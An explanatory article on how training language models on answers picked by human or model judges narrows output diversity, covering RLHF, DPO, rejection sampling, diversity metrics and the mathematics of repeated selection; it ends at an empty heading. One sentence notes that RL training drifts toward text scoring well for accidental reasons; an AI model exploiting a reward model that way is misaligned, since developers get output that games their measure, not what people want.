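# Loss of output diversity when language models are trained on answers chosen by model judges

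## How models are trained on judged answers, and how output variety is measured

Given a piece of text, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Output diversity is how much those answers differ, in wording or in meaning. A novelist who asks for ten plots gains little if all ten are the same plot in different words, and a programmer who has a model try to fix the same bug a hundred times needs the attempts to differ.

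Most language models in public use have been trained on judged answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge ranks or scores them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more probable. The judge can be a person, a reward model fitted to people's choices, an automatic checker such as a set of software tests, or a second language model given written instructions to compare answers (a model judge). This training shifts probability towards some answers and away from others, so it can narrow the range of answers the model produces. How much it narrows that range, and whether a model judge narrows it more than people do, depends on the training method and on how researchers define variety.

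### Where a judge enters training

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, so it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to a prompt that begins a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies the name and then continues with loosely related web text, while Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. All the training that turns a base model into a model like Tülu 3 is called post-training.

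Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token, by minimising their negative log-probability. No judge compares answers at this stage, but someone has still chosen the examples, and if another language model wrote them, the model being trained learns that model's habits.

In the next stage the judge appears. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one, which gives a training pair of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Developers then fit a reward model to these pairs. This is a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single number $r(x,y)$, and the usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ as

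$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Once fitted, the reward model can score any number of new answers without further human work.

Reinforcement learning puts those scores to use. The SFT model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters towards higher scores. Left alone, the process would drift into text that scores well for accidental reasons, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, write the resulting reward as

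$$R(x,y)=RM(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the SFT model assign to answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when these probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Kirk and colleagues used 0.05.

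Probability can still concentrate on a few answers despite the penalty. At the optimum, the model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{RM(x,y)/\beta}$. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores 0.1 higher, then at $\beta=0.05$ it ends up $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Real training stops short of the optimum, but small, consistent differences in score can have large effects.

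Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, rearranges that same formula. If the optimal model is a function of the reward, the reward is also a function of the optimal model, so the language model can stand in for a separate reward model. DPO trains directly on chosen and rejected responses with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

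where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss falls as the gap between the two log-ratios widens. It can therefore fall even while the chosen response itself becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one drops faster. In ordinary DPO the judge does all its work beforehand, when it labels the pairs.

Rejection sampling is simpler still. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of the same book, divides it into four steps: choose prompts and a reward model, generate several answers to each prompt, select the top-scoring answers, and fine-tune the starting model on them with the ordinary SFT loss. A model judge or an automatic checker can replace the reward model. The selection rule affects variety. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four scored answers each, taking the best answer per prompt gives one training example for every prompt. Taking the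 five best answers overall gives two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6, so the fifth prompt is left out of the training data.

Lambert also recommends a control in which the model gets the same fine-tuning on answers picked at random from the same candidates. He proposes it to check whether the reward model helps accuracy, but it would work equally well for diversity, since fine-tuning a model on its own output can change that output however the answers are picked. Some papers also use the term "rejection sampling" for best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model selects the best of N answers when a user asks a question, without any further training of the underlying model.

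In a self-rewarding loop, one model writes several answers to each prompt and then grades them, following a separate instruction that sets out scoring criteria. The highest- and lowest-graded answers become the chosen and rejected responses for DPO, and the trained model writes and grades the answers in the next round. The grading standard therefore changes with the model, for better or worse, whereas an outside judge's standard stays fixed between rounds unless developers replace the judge.

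### Human feedback and AI feedback side by side

AI feedback means preference labels produced by a language model. Training on AI feedback involves most of the same steps as training on human feedback.

| Step | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting point | A base model after SFT | The same |
| 2. Candidates | The model samples two or more answers per prompt | The same |
| 3. Judging | Annotators follow guidelines and mark the better answer; different people see different pairs | A prompted language model reads the answers with written criteria and outputs a preference or a score; one model sees every pair |
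| 4. Use of the labels | Usually to fit a reward model, sometimes for DPO | Either to fit a reward model or for DPO |
| 5. Training | Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, DPO, or rejection sampling | The same |
| 6. Next round | New labels need new human work, so the old reward model often stays in use | The judge can label fresh answers at once |

The third row shows the contrast, and the sixth shows a consequence of it. The two pipelines differ less than their labels suggest. For the summarisation task that Kirk and colleagues studied, human annotators had compared about 64,000 pairs of summaries, but a reward model did all the scoring during reinforcement learning. Both pipelines can therefore end with a single automatic scorer applying one fixed ordering to every answer. They differ in whether that ordering came from many people who partly disagree or from the outputs of one language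 model.

The evidence is also harder to interpret because developers mix sources of feedback, and because language models often grade finished systems that they did not help train. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family that includes a version whose DPO data combine pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs from another method. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 only for grading, to estimate how often people would prefer a model's answers. Their work is still a study of human feedback, because they did not train the model on GPT-4's verdicts.

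### Measures of wording

A diversity metric takes a set of answers and returns one number. The set can contain several answers to one prompt (per-prompt diversity) or one answer to each of many prompts (cross-prompt diversity), and most metrics work on either.

The oldest family counts repeated words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, so "go to bed" contains two 2-grams. The Distinct score is

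$$\mathrm{Distinct}=\frac{N}{C},$$

with $N$ the number of different n-grams in the set and $C$ the total number. It has a flaw that psychologists met decades ago when they measured children's vocabulary: every new word adds to the total, but only a word not yet used adds to the count of different words. Longer texts therefore score lower even when nothing about the choice of words has changed.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the denominator with the number of different tokens that one would expect from $C$ random draws out of a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely tokens. The result is the expectation-adjusted distinct score, or EAD:

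$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

If a random generator draws evenly from 30,522 tokens, the vocabulary size Liu and colleagues used in their tests, nearly all the tokens are different after 100 draws, and Distinct is close to 1. After 30,522 draws, about 19,300 different tokens have come up, and Distinct has fallen to 0.63. EAD is about 1 both times, which is correct because the generator has not changed. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for single tokens. Karouzos and colleagues average it over n-grams of one to five tokens and cap the result at 1.

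EAD depends on how often words and phrases recur within the set. Its correction for length is imperfect because no natural language uses all its words equally often. Liu and colleagues advise using the training data to check whether the score stays level as texts get longer, and warn that it does not for material such as Twitter posts.

Self-BLEU, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks for overlap between answers. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how many n-grams of a translation also occur in reference translations. It combines the matching shares $p_n$ for n-grams of several lengths, usually one to four, with a factor $BP$ that lowers the score of very short texts. Self-BLEU treats each answer in turn as the translation and all the others as references, then averages:

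$$\text{self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j: j\neq i\}\big),\qquad \mathrm{BLEU}=BP\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big).$$

Self-BLEU rises when answers share phrases, so unlike with the other scores, a high value means low diversity. Its computation time grows with the square of the number of texts, which makes it slow on large sets.

### Measures of meaning

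To compare meanings, researchers use a sentence encoder, a smaller neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the mean embedding distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{emb}}=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

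Embedding diversity measures how far apart the answers are on average in topic and content, as the chosen encoder represents them. Papers often call it SBERT or Sentence-BERT diversity, after a widely used type of encoder. The values depend on the encoder, so they can't be compared directly between studies that use different ones.

"The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1940" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an encoder may well place them close together. They cannot both be true. Diversity by natural language inference (NLI) is a measure for this kind of difference. A classifier reads two texts and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, average over both reading orders to get $s_{ij}$, and compute

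$$D_{\mathrm{NLI}}=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}.$$

A value near 0 means the answers entail one another, 1 means they are neutral on average, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. The measure responds to logical disagreement, but it is hard to apply to long answers because these classifiers were trained on single sentences. Kirk and colleagues sample sentences from each answer before comparing, while Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position.

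Averages over pairs have a weakness of their own. Imagine a large sample spread evenly over $m$ wholly unrelated kinds of answer. The mean distance is then about $1-1/m$: 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four, 0.875 for eight. Each doubling of variety moves the score less than the one before. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a remedy from ecology, where researchers report diversity as an effective number of species. They put the pairwise similarities into a $K\times K$ matrix $S$ with ones on the diagonal, divide it by $K$, and take its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$. These sum to 1 and state what share of the set lies along each independent direction. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy:

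$$VS=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi Score of $K$ answers is 1 when all are identical and $K$ when none resembles another. Sixteen answers with a score of 2 are as diverse as two completely unrelated ones. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) classes the score as a measure of a dataset's global properties, since it depends on how many separate directions the answers occupy as well as how far apart they are.

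Suppose we have four answers, and every pair has an embedding similarity of 0.8. The mean distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The Vendi Score uses the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by 4. The direction that all four answers share has the eigenvalue (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.85, and the other three directions have (1 − 0.8)/4 = 0.05 each. The entropy of these eigenvalues is 0.138 + 0.449 = 0.587, so the Vendi Score is $e^{0.587}$, or about 1.8. This means the four answers are about as varied as 1.8 completely different answers.

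If the set instead consists of two pairs of exact duplicates, with a similarity of 0.7 between the pairs, the average similarity is still (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.7)/6 = 0.8 and the mean distance is still 0.2. The eigenvalues become 0.85, 0.15, 0 and 0, and the Vendi Score falls to about 1.5, reflecting duplication that the average doesn't show. But both metrics are computed from the same embeddings, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues point out.

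Mean embedding distance and the Vendi Score do not register a change of wording that leaves the embeddings the same. Suppose the first set of four consists of tips for better sleep, starting with "You should try to avoid late coffee" and then repeating the sentence with "meals", "naps" and "screens" in place of "coffee". The set has 28 words, 10 of them different, so Distinct for single words is 0.36 and EAD is practically the same. Suppose the tips are then reworded as "Skip caffeine once the afternoon has begun", "Finish dinner well before going to bed", "Never doze off when evening is near" and "Put phones and tablets away at night". All 28 words are now different, so Distinct and EAD rise to 1 and self-BLEU drops to zero. Because the advice is the same, an encoder that captured only meaning would return the same embeddings as before, with a mean distance of 0.2 and a Vendi Score of 1.8.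 Embeddings from real encoders would shift a little, since none ignores wording altogether. Lexical and semantic diversity can still change by different amounts, so a claim that a model's outputs have "narrowed" needs to name the measure.

For mathematics and programming, researchers often use a score that never compares answers with one another. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $n\ge k$ samples for a problem include $c$ correct ones, the standard unbiased estimate is

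$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. It responds to whether a model's attempts at a problem ever include a right one. Consider two models on a test of two problems. One solves each problem in half of its attempts, while the other always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At 16 attempts the first model is at practically 100% and the second is still at 50%. The gap that opens as $k$ grows is a sign of lost variety, though an indirect one: a model that writes the same correct proof sixteen times has a perfect pass@16 and no diversity at all on that problem.

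### Why temperature and sample count must match

All these numbers depend on how the researcher samples the answers, mainly on the temperature $T$. A model assigns each possible next token a raw score $z_i$, and the sampler converts the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely, and as $T$ approaches zero every answer comes out the same. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T=1$. At $T=0.6$ their probabilities become 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The chance that two independent draws agree rises from 46% to 59%, and over ten such choices a complete match becomes about twelve times as likely. If a researcher sampled a base model at $T=1$ and its fine-tuned successor at $T=0.6$, the successor would look less varied even if fine-tuning had not changed the model's probabilities. Top-p sampling also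 reduces variety, by keeping only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold $p$.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1.0. Kirk and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for their diversity measurements. Using the same settings for every model allows fair comparisons within each study, but raw scores can't be compared between the two studies because their settings differ. People also use models at each product's own settings, so the variety they see may be higher or lower than the studies measured.

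Most metrics also depend on the number of answers sampled. With every pairwise similarity at 0.8, the Vendi Score is 1.8 for four answers and about 2.7 for sixteen, while the mean distance is 0.2 in both cases. Self-BLEU tends to rise with more samples because each answer has more references to match, and plain Distinct falls as the pool of text grows. Pass@k never decreases as $k$ grows. Mean embedding distance has the same expected value at any sample size, but becomes less noisy with more answers. Both studies drew 16 answers per prompt.

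Answer length is harder to set in advance because the model determines it. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers and that most diversity metrics change with length, so part of a measured difference between two models may come from length.

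## The mathematics of repeated selection by one judge and by several

Diversity metrics measure a model at one point in time. When developers train a model in rounds, the answers a judge selects in one round determine what the model generates in the next, so the judge's mild preference can compound. How much it compounds depends partly on whether every selection follows the same preference.

Suppose that when a model is asked for a joke, it tells a pun 50 percent of the time, an animal joke 30 percent of the time and a knock-knock joke 20 percent of the time. For each training example, it writes four jokes and a judge keeps a pun if there is one, otherwise an animal joke, and a knock-knock joke only if all four are knock-knock jokes. The model then learns to tell the three kinds in exactly the proportions the judge kept. The probability that four jokes include no pun is $0.5^4$, or 6.25 percent,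 so after one round puns make up 93.75 percent. The probability that all four are knock-knock jokes is $0.2^4$, or 0.16 percent, which leaves 6.09 percent for animal jokes. In the second round, a set of four lacks a pun only about 15 times in a million, so puns make up more than 99.99 percent. If an encoder treated the three kinds as unrelated and all jokes of one kind as identical, the Vendi Score of a large sample would fall from 2.8 to 1.3 after the first round and to practically 1 after the second.

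A judge's favourite kind of answer can become dominant even if it is uncommon at the start. A judge that preferred knock-knock jokes would raise their share from 20 percent to 59 percent in the first round and 97 percent in the second.

### Selection by a single reward

Real judges are less strict than this. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a judge who usually picks the better answer but sometimes a worse one. They had image generators in mind, such as Midjourney, which offers a user four pictures and enlarges the one the user chooses. The model draws $K$ candidates $x_1,\dots,x_K$, and the judge picks one by an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options:

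$$P(\text{pick } x_k)=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

Developers then retrain the model on only the selected answers. The formula is the same whether the reward $r$ comes from a person, a reward model or a prompted language model.

Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $x$ after $t$ rounds. If the retrained model reproduces the distribution of the picks perfectly, then

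$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(x_j)}}\right],$$

where the average runs over the other $K-1$ candidates. The factor in brackets is always below $K$, so with two candidates no answer can more than double its probability in one round. With many candidates, the sum in the denominator comes close to $K$ times the model's average value of $e^{r}$. The two $K$s cancel, and the update becomes

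$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

An answer's new probability is its old one times the exponential of its reward, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Over $t$ rounds the exponentials multiply, so $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the formula for the optimum of RLHF with a drift penalty of strength $\beta=1/t$, so adding a round is equivalent to weakening the penalty. The $\beta$ of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used would correspond to twenty rounds. The equivalence is surprising because the loop only trains the model to imitate selected answers, with no explicit reward maximisation.

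If puns have a reward of 1, animal jokes 0.5 and knock-knock jokes 0, the shares move from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 66, 24 and 10 percent after one round of this softer selection. After five rounds they are 95.1, 4.7 and 0.3 percent, and after ten rounds puns are at 99.6 percent, so the softer judge also leaves almost nothing but puns, though it takes more rounds.

A short calculation explains why differences in reward eventually disappear. Averaging $e^{r}$ over the updated distribution gives

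$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any finite $K$, each round raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]/e^{r_*}$, where $r_*$ is the highest reward within the starting model's reach. The average therefore rises as long as the answers still differ in reward. Because it can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, the gains must shrink towards zero, and so must the variance. The variance need not fall in every round, however. If the judge's favourite answer starts at 5 percent of all answers, the variance grows as the favourite's share approaches half, then declines.

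Repeated selection eliminates variance in the reward, but not necessarily all variety in the answers. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to its starting distribution restricted to the answers with the highest reward, provided those answers had some probability at the start. Answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. If puns and animal jokes tied, they would end at 62.5 and 37.5 percent. An automatic checker that gives every correct proof a 1 and every other proof a 0 would therefore preserve all the different correct proofs, at least in this idealised loop. A reward model that outputs scores with many decimal places almost never produces an exact tie, so selection can keep favouring some answers over others that a reader would call equally good.

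Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on toy data and images, but not on text. In the image experiments, a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, produced 50,000 pictures per round, of which 2,500 were selected. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, the generator's output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it assigned. This rule was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions grew increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A model judge told to reward clarity could narrow the range of topics in the same way if it tended to give some topics higher clarity scores.

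### What a supply of real data changes

The loop behaves differently if every round also includes data that the judge did not select. Ferbach and colleagues mix selected answers with reference data, which can be human-made or come from the initial model:

$$p_{t+1}=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(\text{distribution of the picks}).$$

No answer's probability can now fall below $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its reference value. In the joke example with the strict judge, suppose half of each round's training data consists of jokes in the original proportions. Puns then settle at about 75 percent, animal jokes at 15 and knock-knock jokes at 10, instead of puns reaching 100 percent.

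Two theorems describe the general case. The first is that the average of $e^{r}$ stays above its starting value, so selection still improves the answers by the judge's standard. The second is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference data never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$ if $\lambda<1/(K-1)$. This condition is demanding because it requires selected answers to make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. With four candidates, more than three quarters of the data would have to be reference data. On CIFAR-10, a less demanding mixture with one third selected images kept the ten classes roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

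Developers can also add each round's selected answers to a growing pool that still contains the original data. Without selection, a growing pool largely prevents the loss of variance seen when each round's output replaces the last. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that selection can undo this protection. Their selection rule keeps the samples closest to a fixed local target, as might happen if a hospital checked synthetic records only against its own patients. For normally distributed data, the pool's average moves to the target and the variance still falls to zero, as a power of the number of rounds.

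This fits with Ferbach and colleagues' result because the real data are a shrinking fraction of a growing pool. If each round adds a batch as large as the original data, the originals make up $1/(t+1)$ of the pool after $t$ rounds. In the joke example with the strict judge, the share of jokes other than puns would fall from 50 percent of the pool to 28, 19 and 14 percent in three rounds, to 5.7 percent after nine, and to 0.6 percent after 99. This decline is far slower than in the loop without old data, but the share still approaches zero.

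Qiao and colleagues ran 200-round simulations on four families of non-standard distributions. Accumulating data without selection left its spread at 95 to 104 percent of the starting value, while accumulating it with selection reduced the spread to between 1.5 and 14 percent. In the family made up of clusters of unequal size, the smallest cluster held 21 to 28 percent of the weight under accumulation without selection and 16 to 17 percent with selection. It vanished, or fell to about 1 percent, when each round's selected samples replaced the old data. Biased selection therefore puts minority kinds of output at risk even when data accumulate, but within 200 rounds of these experiments they disappeared only under replacement.

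In a smaller test on text, Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on news summaries and kept the outputs whose wording overlapped most with summaries of technology news. The model then did worse on other topics than it did when outputs were selected at random. This is evidence of lost coverage, although the test did not measure diversity directly.

### Two rewards that disagree

All of these loops have one standard of selection. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, keep the rest of the setting and change that. Before each selection, chance decides which of two rewards applies: $r_1$ with probability $q$, and $r_2$ otherwise. With many candidates the update is

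$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right].$$

Each reward has its own denominator, which can prevent collapse. When the answers that $r_1$ favours become rare, the average of $e^{r_1}$ falls, so those that remain get a larger boost whenever $r_1$ applies. In the extreme case, where each reward overwhelmingly favours its own kind of answer and there are always enough candidates, every selection under $r_1$ returns an answer that $r_1$ favours, however rare such answers have become. Their share of the training data is then $q$.

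Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, had derived the same update for a loop in which some users deliberately choose bad answers. They prove that the honest users' average $e^{r}$ keeps rising as long as the two rewards are positively correlated over the model's current answers. If the correlation is negative, this average may stall or oscillate. A second judge who mostly agrees with the first therefore does little to stop the first judge's favourites from dominating the model's output.

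For their guarantee, Falahati and colleagues assume that both rewards are bounded. They also assume that the answers close to optimal for $r_1$ form a separate region from those close to optimal for $r_2$, and that the starting model gives both regions some probability. Everything outside the two regions must lose probability in every round. Finally, leakage must be limited, meaning that $r_1$ must score answers in the other region clearly lower than those in its own region, and likewise for $r_2$. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are these gaps in score and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance that defines "close to optimal", the leakage factors are $\kappa_i=e^{-(\Delta_i-2\varepsilon)}$.

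Under these assumptions, and if $\kappa_1<q<1-\kappa_2$, the share $a_t$ of answers in the first region eventually stays between two limits, apart from an error that shrinks to zero:

$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}\;\le\; a_t\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}.$$

If $q=0.6$ and both rewards have a net gap of 2 points, the leakage factors are 0.135 and the first region ends up with between 54 and 69 percent. As the gap grows, both bounds approach 60 percent. With a net gap of half a point, the factors are 0.61, which fails the condition, so the theorem does not apply. When the guarantee holds, the variance of both rewards stays positive, unlike in the loop with one reward.

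The assumption about answers outside the two regions excludes the ordinary case of a good compromise. For example, one judge might give rhymed poems 2 points and free verse 0, while another does the reverse, with each deciding half of the selections. The model writes equal numbers of both, plus a very few prose poems, which both judges give 1.5 points. The update multiplies the share of prose poems by about 1.07 in each round, and eventually the model writes nothing else. If each judge gave them only 1 point, they would disappear. Disagreement between judges can therefore end in a single kind of answer, if every judge scores that kind fairly highly. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge this case and say that such a compromise has to count as a region of its own.

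They also interpret their limit using bargaining theory. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two parties should settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without one. Here the parties are the two rewards, and each one's fallback is its average score if every answer falls in the other's region. On a mixture with share $\alpha$ for the first region, the gains are proportional to $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Weighting each party by how often it decides makes the product proportional to $\alpha^{q}(1-\alpha)^{1-q}$, which is largest at $\alpha=q$. The loop ends at this same share when leakage vanishes and each reward is constant within each region. The interpretation covers only mixtures of two fixed kinds of answer, so it leaves out the compromises that human bargainers usually look for.

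### How the guarantee held up in experiments

In a two-dimensional simulation by Falahati and colleagues with 100 candidates per selection, the final shares of the two regions closely matched $q$ for values from 0.1 to 0.9. When they moved the two optimal points closer together, a single compromise cluster replaced the mixture once the points were about 2 apart.

The results on CIFAR-10 images were less tidy. Each reward favoured one class, and the researchers measured the entropy of the classes in the output after 25 rounds. The exponential of this entropy is an effective number of classes, on the same principle as the Vendi Score. It was 1.0 with one reward, 3.0 with two equally frequent rewards, and 5.4 with five. When one of two rewards applied only 30 percent of the time, it was again 1.0. A 30–70 split between the two favoured classes would have given 1.8, so the minority preference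 had almost disappeared. When that reward applied 40 percent of the time, the effective number was 2.2.

Further image experiments replaced the classifier with three existing reward models for picture quality. Using all three in rotation preserved quality and diversity best. Rotating between two models without the aesthetics reward lost nearly as much variance in aesthetic scores as using a single reward, so rotation mainly protects differences that affect at least one judge's score.

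For text, Falahati and colleagues ran 30 rounds on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model. In each round, the model wrote 500 continuations and was fine-tuned on those selected by a reward model for helpfulness, a safety classifier, or one of the two at random. Distinct for 2-grams ended near 0.60 when the two alternated at random and at 0.47 to 0.49 with either alone. This is the most relevant of their experiments for language models, but Distinct measures only wording and depends on text length. In another text experiment, a small GPT-2-style model trained on two conflicting length targets kept a wider spread of lengths the further apart the targets were. The rewards scored length itself, so this result is only weak evidence about variety in content.

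### Individual verdicts and pooled verdicts

A minority preference may disappear because the judges see too few candidates at a time. Suppose a kind of answer has become rare, with share $a$, and strict judges who favour it make a fraction $q$ of the selections. A set of $K$ candidates contains one such answer with probability of about $Ka$, so its share in the next round is about $qKa$. The share recovers only if $qK$ is greater than 1. With 100 candidates, it recovers even if these judges make only 10 percent of the selections, but with two candidates they must make more than half.

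Now let 60 percent of raters always prefer rhymed poems and 40 percent always prefer free verse, and let the model start with 80 percent rhymed poems. If one rater, drawn at random, picks the best of four, a rhymed poem wins when a rhyme-lover decides and at least one candidate rhymes, or when the other kind of rater decides and all four rhyme:

$$a_{t+1}=0.6\,\big[1-(1-a_t)^4\big]+0.4\,a_t^4.$$

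The share of rhymed poems falls to 76.3 percent, then to 73.4, and settles near 68. It stays above 60 because raters who prefer free verse sometimes have to choose among four rhymed poems. If the same raters, with the same preferences, instead decide every set by majority vote, a rhymed poem wins whenever the set contains one, and the share rises to 99.8 percent in one round.

| How the verdict arises | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Long run |
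|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater picks the best of four | 80% | 76.3% | 73.4% | about 68% |
| Majority vote picks the best of four | 80% | 99.8% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| One random rater picks the better of two | 80% | 83.2% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry choice among many candidates, with one reward fitted to all raters | 80% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 100% |

Disagreement between raters thus preserves variety only if the procedure doesn't erase it before training. The third row shows that pairwise comparison erases it even when no vote is taken. Suppose 60 percent of judges always prefer a rhymed poem to a free-verse poem, and the other 40 percent always prefer the free-verse poem. Unless developers record who judged which pair, the resulting labels look the same as those from a single undecided judge who picks rhyme 60 percent of the time.

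A reward model fitted to human labels also pools the labellers' preferences. To match the 60 percent preference for rhyme, the Bradley–Terry formula needs a score difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. The minority's opinion makes this difference smaller, but the reward still favours rhyme in every comparison. Picking the highest-scoring of four poems under this reward therefore gives the same result as the majority vote. Softer selection among many candidates multiplies the odds of rhyme by 1.5 in each round, as in the last row of the table. At the optimum of RLHF with $\beta=0.05$, the odds would grow by a factor of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. DPO uses the same formula, so it also pools preferences, even though it trains on individually judged pairs.

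Human feedback in its usual form therefore fits the single-judge case of Ferbach and colleagues, as does a prompted language model. Whether a model judge narrows output faster than a reward model fitted to people depends on how decisive and consistent its scores are and how closely it agrees with human annotators. Only measurement can settle this. Mathematically, the case that protects diversity does not require human judges. A developer could reproduce the loop of Falahati and colleagues with model judges alone by drawing a different written criterion at random for each selection from a large set of candidates.

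Qiao and colleagues offer indirect evidence that keeping judgments separate matters. They divided image collections unevenly among ten parties and compared two ways of using all ten as references. One method computed a kind of average of the ten collections and selected images close to it. The other let each party score every image and chose a set that served all parties, with diminishing returns for serving the same party again. They measured diversity by recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover. After ten rounds, recall was higher with separate scores on all three datasets: 0.58 against 0.57 on CIFAR-10, 0.71 against 0.63 on STL-10, and 0.71 against 0.62 on the face collection CelebA. The methods also differ in other respects, so the gap can't be attributed to averaging alone.

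### What the idealizations leave out

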